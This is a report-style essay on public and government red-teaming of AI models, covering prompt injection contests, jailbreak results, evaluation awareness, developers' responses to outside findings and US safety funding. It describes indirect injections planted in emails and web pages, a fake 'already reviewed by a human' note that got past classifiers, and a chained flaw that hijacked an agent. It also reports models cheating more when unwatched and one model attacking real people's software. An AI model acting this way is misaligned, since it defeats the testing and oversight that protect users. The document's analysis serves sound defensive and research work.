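Another drawback of using the card as the standard is that the developer writes it, and a developer who claims very little gives testers very little to disprove. The winning report partly got around this by showing that the card had left out something important. Singh and colleagues raise the broader question of who gets to define problematic behaviour. Shea-Blymyer also wondered how much the percentages mean. If a model refuses 95% of toxic questions in general but only 90% of those about left-handed people, does the card need correcting? A participant who tries enough groups will probably find one with a lower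 refusal rate by chance.

### A government exercise without a published report

In September and October 2024, NIST ran a pilot exercise with Humane Intelligence, one of the groups behind the 2023 contest. Any adult living in the United States could enrol online, and 457 people did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). Participants tested three language models, trying to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

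The organisers invited the 30 highest scorers to a second round that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Four companies had volunteered systems for testing. One participant wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that the systems ranged from basic chat to generating video avatars. The participants had to make the systems misbehave in six categories of risk and judge whether NIST's guidance on generative AI was a useful framework for this kind of testing.

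They found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, but NIST never published the results. The same participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team had written a report, noted that this was in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, and told readers to "draw your own conclusions". When Wired published the story that August, its sources said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. The timing makes this plausible, but the explanation comes mostly from anonymous sources.

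The four companies may still have learned something from the exercise, but other developers could not check their own products for the same faults, and the public could not see whether NIST's framework had worked. The Decoder notes that new federal guidelines were by then calling for the same sort of testing. In 2023 the main threat to openness had been the companies' lawyers, and openness was still a problem when the government hosted the exercise.

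Singapore's government seems to have made more use of its contest. In late 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority worked with Humane Intelligence to test models for bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom helped organise the contest, report that it produced data for building new tests and identified areas for further work, which the government is pursuing.

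### Paying people to attack agents

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security startup Gray Swan ran a contest to attack AI agents. In each of 44 scenarios, an agent had simulated tools and rules to follow, and participants tried to make it break the rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Prizes totalled $171,800, and the sponsors were developers and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

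Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. More than 62,000 of the attacks (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour the organisers targeted.

The researchers mostly report success rates per user session instead of per attempt, which gives a higher average of 12.7%. Direct attacks, in which the participant talks to the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27.1%. This gap is worrying because a person using an agent for ordinary work could fall victim to an indirect attack.

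More capable models resisted attacks somewhat better overall, but there were big exceptions, so a developer can't assume that its next, bigger model will solve the problem. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to fool, and o3-mini and o4-mini differed substantially in resistance despite having similar abilities. Extra reasoning time didn't consistently help either. Anthropic's Claude models resisted best.

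*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also tested a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Within 10 to 100 tries, most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, so an attacker who can beat the most resistant model may need little extra work to beat the others.

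Late in 2025 Gray Swan held another contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with a stricter test of success. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave the user an answer that showed no sign of it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final scoring, and against Gemini in all of them. Once again more capable models did only slightly better, and with so few models the difference could easily be chance.

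These comparisons are more trustworthy than any that the 2023 DEF CON results could support. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. The organisers also recorded every attempt, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Dividing the successes by only the 67,634 submitted attempts would have given a success rate of 12.8%, four times the rate across all attempts. All the 2023 success rates counted only submitted attempts.

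The rates still don't predict what will happen to users. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. They also had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as a measure of security in real deployments. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, because it sells software that detects such attacks. But staff from the developers and from the British and American government institutes co-wrote the paper, which makes a slanted analysis less likely.

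### Contests run by developers

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the classifiers it uses to screen chats. Participants had to get a Claude model protected by these classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four people got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden question. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

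OpenAI's contest that August had a much wider scope. It offered $500,000 for previously unreported faults in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. As at DEF CON in 2024, participants wrote reports with reproducible evidence, and a panel of experts judged the reports. OpenAI suggested looking for behaviour such as deception, sabotage and deliberately poor performance in tests, which would be hard for an automatic scorer to recognise.

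Anthropic could act on the results the same day by changing the classifiers on its own servers. OpenAI had already released its model and could not recall the copies, so the reports were more likely to help with later models.

### The contests of 2026

Gray Swan now runs its prompt injection contest regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five rounds in 2026 by the end of August. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the 2025 round, explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that a fixed set of attacks isn't enough because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular defences. A model that resists every attack in an existing collection might therefore still fall to a new one.

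Gray Swan launched a $300,000 challenge with leading AI developers on 20 October 2026, according to its *Latest News*. It advertised the prize pool as the largest ever, although OpenAI had offered more the year before. The challenge is probably the three-week contest that Reflection says it is co-sponsoring. If so, participants are attacking agents inside the kind of software that customers use, and developers should learn more about real risk from the results than they can from scenarios with simulated tools.

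In one of the smaller academic contests, held at a workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference, teams tried to disrupt models for self-driving cars. They knew which model they were attacking in the first phase but not in the second. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) records that 21 teams qualified for the second phase. Contestants also had to submit technical reports, and the organisers struck out two teams' scores after reviewing them.

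### What prizes change

Contests with larger prizes have drawn far more work from each participant:

| Contest | Time available | Prize money | Participants | Attempts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 50 minutes a turn | None (three graphics cards) | 2,244 | 73 |
| Anthropic's classifiers, February 2025 | About a week | $55,000 | 339 | About 900 |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI, spring 2025 | A month | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | About 900 |
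| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | Three weeks | $40,000 | 464 | 585 |

Organisers count attempts differently, so only the large gap between the first row and the others means much. Extra time must explain much of that gap, but the money gave people a reason to use the time. Paying people is also a cheap way to find faults, as the spring 2025 contest paid less than $3 for each successful attack.

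Money also seems to attract a few very skilled people. Dziemian and colleagues think that a small number of participants had an outsized effect on the results. They identified five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with little rewording, and in four of these families, a single person wrote every attack. Without those four people, the models would have looked somewhat safer than they were. The lay participants who were so useful in 2023 have a smaller role in a contest like this.

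A contest that pays for thousands of successful attacks needs a quick way to recognise them. In 39 of the Arena's 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken a specified action, such as opening a garage door. This makes scoring consistent as well as fast, but it steers participants toward harms that happen in one identifiable step. They have no reason to look for an agent that gives some customers slightly worse advice than others, which might do more damage over a year.

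Human judges can recognise such harms, but they are slow. At DEF CON in 2024, they worked the whole weekend judging a contest with 495 participants. For its spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan used automatic judges first and let participants appeal to human experts at the government institutes.

Paying for each success also encourages people to repeat whatever works. Gray Swan therefore offered some prizes for speed and for being first to break a model, as well as for total successes, and added new scenarios every week.

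The wording of the instructions matters too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 red-teaming exercises by people and 190 automated methods. The instructions ranged from a vague request to make the AI behave badly to detailed lists of harms. The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises, including the two run by Gray Swan, and rewrote them to vary which harms they named and how precisely. An AI attacker followed the rewritten instructions in 22,500 attacks on five models.

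Very general and very specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. Success rates were higher for instructions that included examples and lower for those that defined the harm. People may not respond to instructions as the AI attacker did, but that doesn't affect Feffer and colleagues' main practical point that an organiser who names a harm in the instructions largely decides what the contest will find. A published success rate therefore means little without the instructions.

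### Why a contest can't prove a model safe

A single successful attack shows that a fault exists, but not that it can be triggered reliably. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

Failed attacks are much weaker evidence than successful ones. If 1,000 independent attempts on a model all fail, the usual statistical rule is that the true success rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that read a million emails containing attacks could be compromised by as many as 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the contest's attacks resemble the ones criminals will use later. The 1,000 failures don't show how well a new kind of attack would work.

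Anthropic's experience with its classifiers shows that a failure to break them in private testing does not prove that they can't be beaten. In a private test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In the later public test, someone found one within a week. Anthropic had by then adjusted the system to refuse fewer harmless requests, which may have made it easier to beat.

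A low success rate doesn't offer much protection against a persistent attacker either. If each attempt on a model has a 0.5% chance of working, as with Claude Opus 4.5, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. In the Arena, each model's successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of faults to find.

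Measuring how much work it takes to break a model is therefore more useful than asking whether anyone can break it. By that measure, there has been clear progress. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, says that the institute's experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. A delay of a few hours might deter a casual attacker, but probably not a criminal group with money at stake.

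### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which is becoming harder to believe. On 2 December 2026, UK AISI reported on its testing of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

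Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

The 96% does not show how far the results were off, because a model can consider whether it is in a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's own figures come a little closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company's analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

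In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make a safety test close to useless if the model worked out for itself what the test was for.

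In contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied behaved worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and true and false descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. So a model that guesses wrongly about what the testers want can look more dangerous than it is.

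Even so, testers should not excuse bad behaviour just because a model thinks the situation is fake. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack software belonging to real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

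Test awareness probably distorts prompt injection contests less than tests of whether a model will misbehave on its own, because participants are trying to trick the model, and it may be tricked even when it is trying to behave well. But a model that recognises a staged inbox might treat the emails in it more cautiously than it would in real use, which would make it look safer than it is. This would have been hard to detect in the 2025 Arena because the organisers had switched off most models' written reasoning, where signs that a model suspects a test usually appear.

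The most direct remedy is to compare test results with real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between them. Outsiders can't easily do the same, because the records of real use belong to the developers.

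## Whether companies fix what outside testers find

Contests and expert tests have produced a long public record of what frontier models do wrong. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026), looks for evidence that developers act on that record.

The researchers began with 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers kept the 211 findings that were adverse, rested on test evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

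Using the companies' frameworks was sensible, because a company cannot easily call a problem trivial if its own rules treat it as serious. However, the frameworks mostly cover severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so using them as a filter probably excluded many everyday faults.

Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

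Governments did not make up for this. Casper and colleagues documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### An answer and a non-answer

OpenAI responded well to flaws that outside testers found in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. In July 2025, it worked with CAISI, the US government's testing body, to look for security holes in the product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in.

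CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. In its account, OpenAI names the tester, describes the danger and says how long the repair took, but it doesn't say what the engineers changed.

Companies responded much less clearly to a 2026 test of ten chatbots. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, for example by suggesting targets and weapons.

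SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* summarises the companies' replies. Meta argued that simulated tests did not reflect how people really use chatbots, and pointed to its continuing investment in safety. OpenAI said it was constantly refining its models and that the testers had used adversarial tactics. In SOFX's account, neither company named anything it had changed because of the test. By contrast, Google said Gemini had since received stricter filters for content involving minors and violence, and Character.AI mentioned new limits on users under 18. But these two replies might not meet Casper and colleagues' definition, because it is unclear whether either company credited the test for the change.

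This test may fall outside the 179 findings, since journalists and campaigners ran it and the harm is smaller than most harms that safety frameworks cover. Still, Meta's reply shows how a company can respond to a finding without addressing it. Meta may be right that the test was artificial, but parents still don't know what its chatbot would say to a real 13-year-old.

### What the 86% measures

The 86% is the share of serious findings without an adequate public answer. The share of faults that companies did not fix could be much lower, because companies can fix faults without saying so.

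For example, the security firm Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that put users' Gmail data at risk. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that OpenAI told Radware it had fixed the flaw on 3 September. If OpenAI published nothing about it, a study using Casper and colleagues' definition would record no response, even though users were safer.

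Companies have some good reasons for keeping quiet. A detailed description of a repair can show attackers where to look next. A public admission can also be used in a lawsuit, as OpenAI's was when California sued it over the Hugging Face attack.

Nobody knows how many of the 154 unanswered findings led to unannounced repairs. If half did, companies would have acted on 25 + 77 = 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. If none did, the figure would be 14%. The share of findings successfully repaired could be even lower than 14%, because a company can announce a new safeguard that doesn't work.

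The obvious remedy is for the original testers to repeat their attacks on the current model and publish the results, which would at least show whether the fault was still there. They don't need the company's cooperation as long as they can still use the model and kept a record of the original attacks.

Casper and colleagues find limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. This is a serious criticism even if most of the faults are gone. When a company says nothing, its customers can't tell whether they are still at risk, and other developers don't learn that their models may need the same repair.

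### Repairs after government testing

The best evidence that outside testing leads to fixes comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025 about their work with the American and British government institutes.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again. The two teams met about once a week.

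The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its products and how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers. For instance, the testers found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed them. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Developing a new universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they finished.

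Anthropic had both institutes test the classifiers that screen conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers could get past early versions by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack, not just the one method.

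The redesign is especially valuable because fixing the underlying weakness also protects against attacks that nobody has tried yet. If a company blocks only the exact prompt in a report, an attacker may get through by rewording it.

Government expertise has also helped with nuclear safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions that the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Anthropic was already using the classifier on conversations with Claude and planned to share the approach with other developers.

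These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI doesn't list the individual reports or say how many it acted on, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the reported problems were fixed, even though this project is unusually well documented.

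The companies' evidence probably overstates how often they fix what outside testers find, while the Belfer study probably understates it. OpenAI and Anthropic had a strong incentive to describe their successes. Casper and colleagues could count only findings that had become public, so they would have missed weaknesses that testers reported privately and companies then fixed.

The government projects also had advantages that most outside testing lacks. Both companies had invited the testers, and both wanted to fix the faults, since a jailbreak embarrasses the developer as well as endangering the public. Most of the faults were in safeguards that ran on the companies' own servers, where engineers can change them quickly. A fault such as a tendency to deceive users would be harder to remove, because the model may have learned it in training.

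### How companies control what outsiders learn

Companies still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the safety reports that developers release with new models, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and in some cases the developers helped fund them.

Thorough testing requires data, logs and model access that only the developer can provide. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers therefore largely decide what is tested, who tests it and what the public sees.

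Governments sometimes withhold information too. The UK institute assessed four leading models without saying which was which, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). This may have made companies more willing to take part, but it prevented outsiders from checking whether the developer of a weak model had improved it. Casper and colleagues had to leave such findings out of their 211.

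### Why reports go astray

Uninvited testers have the more basic problem of getting the right person to read their report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited the flaw they had found. Some post jailbreaks on social media instead, which tells attackers about the flaw at the same time as the company.

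The reporting forms also differ widely in what they accept and how much they ask:

| Reporting system | What it accepts | Required questions | Total questions | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google (AI bug bounty) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
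| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |

Short forms are easier for the tester, but they often leave out details the company needs. Claude, for example, comes in several versions, and people can reach it through Anthropic's website or through other companies' products. An engineer who knows only that "Claude" gave a dangerous answer may be unable to reproduce it.

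Gray Swan's contests showed that many flaws affect several companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A tester who finds the same vulnerability in Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT therefore has to fill in three forms to alert all three companies, with at least 17 required answers in total (5 + 8 + 4). If the tester tells only one company, the other two may never hear about it.

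Some flaws go unreported because testers fear punishment. To find out whether a safeguard works, a tester usually has to try to get round it, and companies' terms of service often forbid that. The company might close the tester's account or sue. The risk is greatest with sexual images of children, because possessing the evidence that a model produced them can be a crime. Few of the 12 systems have instructions for testers in that situation.

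Even a report that reaches the right company may get no answer, because a voluntary reporting channel gives the tester no right to a decision, a date or an explanation.

### Safe harbour and shared reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes two protections for people who test models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against them if they follow its rules for disclosing faults. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for the testing. The second promise matters because researchers can't finish the work without an account.

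Some companies invited outsiders to apply for early access or gave them free computing credits. The paper calls these useful first steps, but the companies still choose who takes part. A safe harbour would also protect researchers the companies would never have picked, including their critics.

The proposal is itself a voluntary commitment, though an unusually easy one to check, because anyone can read a company's terms of service. Its main weakness is that a company can only make promises about its own behavior and can't stop a prosecutor from bringing a case, which is one reason others have asked governments to clarify the law.

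Coordinated flaw disclosure is a process for handling flaws after testers find them. In ordinary software security, the finder tells the affected companies privately, an independent coordinator can help them work together, and the public usually learns the details once a fix is ready. In 2024, Sven Cattell of AI Village and two co-authors proposed a version for AI that would also cover flaws involving no attacker, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to one group of people. Longpre and colleagues developed the idea further in 2025, and FLARE-AI is their attempt to put it into practice.

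FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting AI flaws. The tester first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, could be used maliciously, or involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form doesn't accept the report and directs the tester to the proper authorities. Otherwise, later questions depend on earlier answers, and only six questions are compulsory. The tester can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy, to avoid creating a list of unrepaired flaws that criminals could steal.

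OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the form, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it. This is real progress, mostly in delivering reports. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Two years after proposing safe harbour, they still describe it as essential.

### A duty to answer

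None of these measures requires a company to respond to what outside testers find. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. In those industries, formal procedures often set out what happens after someone finds a danger. They conclude that similar procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies act more consistently.

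American drug regulation offers a good model. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns of a serious new risk from a medicine already on sale, it can give the manufacturer 30 days to propose a label change or explain in writing why it thinks none is needed. If the FDA is not persuaded, it can order the change. It can also order a recall of a dangerous food product if the company refuses to withdraw it.

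Even a weaker duty can be useful, as in transport. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. However, the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation addressed to the department within 90 days, and the board publicly tracks what happens to its recommendations. If the department refuses one, the refusal and the reasons for it are public, so others can challenge them.

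A similar rule for AI could give a developer 30 days to repair a serious fault or explain why it won't. The developer could send sensitive details to a government institute and publish only a short summary. The rule would need a way to filter reports, since a large developer might receive thousands of trivial or mistaken ones. It could at first cover only findings from government institutes and accredited evaluators.

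Existing AI rules only partly address whether companies fix what outside testers find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and OpenAI only "when available and feasible". Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the state's law, not whether it has dealt with each fault that outsiders reported.

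CAISI and UK AISI are best placed to press companies to respond to findings, because they have the expertise and, at some companies, the access. But both work with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements that don't give them the power to order a fix. They can report a flaw and test the fix if the company lets them.

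## United States funding for AI research institutes and safety research

Nobody yet knows a dependable way to remove some faults from AI models, such as a tendency to deceive users. The US government funds a little research on how to do so, partly through the National Science Foundation (NSF), and much more on how to put AI to use.

### The seven institutes of May 2023

In May 2023, the White House announced $140 million for seven new National AI Research Institutes. Each is a group of researchers, usually from several universities, working on one theme under a lead university. NSF had funded the first seven institutes in 2020, and then 11 more for $220 million. Each new institute can receive up to $20 million over five years, according to *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, from the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS),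 one of the 2023 institutes.

NSF, several other federal agencies and IBM provided the money. Some of it was not new, because NSF had already announced one of the seven institutes, on children's speech, in January 2023.

| Institute | Lead university | Subject | Funders | Risks or uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS | Maryland | Whether people can trust AI, and which policies would help | NSF, NIST | Risks |
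| ACTION | California, Santa Barbara | AI agents that help defend computer networks | NSF, Homeland Security, IBM | Uses |
| AI-CLIMATE | Minnesota | Farming and forestry that limit climate change | Agriculture | Uses |
| ARNI | Columbia | Links between AI and the brain | NSF, Defense | Neither |
| AI-SDM | Carnegie Mellon | Decisions in disasters and public health | NSF | Uses |
| INVITE | Illinois | Teaching software that builds persistence and teamwork | NSF, Education | Uses |
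| AI4ExceptionalEd | Buffalo | Screening children for speech and language problems | NSF, Education | Uses |

The last column is a judgement based on how NSF describes each institute. An institute counts under "risks" if its main aim is to understand or reduce harm from AI, and under "uses" if its main aim is to use AI for some job. Only TRAILS counts under "risks". If every institute receives the full $20 million and all of TRAILS's work is on risks, the share of funding for risks is 20 ÷ 140, or about 14%.

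A broader count could add ACTION, because attackers also use AI, and AI-SDM, because it aims for robust and trustworthy AI. The share would then be 60 ÷ 140, or 43%. A reader who worries mainly about biological weapons or models escaping human control might put the share close to zero, because NSF describes TRAILS in terms of ethics, human rights, public participation and governance, and mentions neither danger. The White House left the subject of TRAILS out of its list of the institutes' fields.

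### A smaller programme devoted to safety

In February 2023, before the White House announcement, NSF had invited applications to a programme much better suited to reducing AI risk. It planned to award $20 million in grants over two years through *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a seventh of the sum for the institutes. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

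Private donors helped fund the programme. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that worked closely with the foundation Good Ventures, recommended $5 million, a quarter of the planned total. Outsiders can't tell whether NSF would have run such a programme alone. If it would not have, Open Philanthropy's involvement may have mattered more than the money.

Applicants had to say in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and provide evidence. NSF excluded work on defending systems against adversaries, so a project on jailbreaks or prompt injections would not have qualified.

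At the end of October 2023, NSF announced the first grants, $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most of the projects concerned machines that act in the physical world. For example, a team at the University of Virginia set out to build a framework that tests self-driving software in rare but realistic situations, finds where it fails, and improves it to prevent the same failures. Other projects dealt with power grids and home robots.

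Two of the 11 projects were clearly about generative AI. Harvard researchers wanted mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. A team from UCLA and Illinois planned to develop algorithms that check and enforce safety limits on a model's output. If NSF divided the money evenly, these two projects together got about $2 million. Some of the other projects, such as Wisconsin's work on recognising data unlike a system's training data, might still help with chatbots.

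A second deadline followed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

### New priorities and unsettled budgets

In 2025 NSF announced another $100 million for institutes, with the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel as partners. According to NSF, the money supports five institutes and a hub that connects the network. Three of the institutes had been running since 2020 and work on generative AI, classroom assistants and the design of molecules. A fourth seeks new materials. The fifth, led by Brown University, will develop AI assistants that are "safer, more effective" and better at adapting to each user. It is the only one whose description mentions safety, which is listed alongside other aims.

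The Trump administration was more interested in safety research than this list suggests. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), the White House admits that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. The plan calls for breakthroughs in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits people set) and robustness against attack. It asks the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, to lead a programme on all three with NSF and the government's testing centre, CAISI. The White House wants this research because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

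The resulting programme is called AI Forge. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a forum of companies, universities and government agencies will choose and fund university projects that address challenges already set out in the programme's reports. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities for information. Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants, expects awards of about $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year. The largest award would therefore provide about $3 million in one year, compared with $375,000 a year from the largest Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant if spread over four years.

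The questions are also closer to current worries about frontier models. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the forum's website, lists a second round of topics that includes controlling AI systems that do research on their own and checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. But progress has been slow. In late August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

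CAISI's budget is small. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to a letter from House members published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. For 2027 the administration proposed raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to slides from NIST (2026).

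In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so Congress would still have to approve the centre's funding each year.

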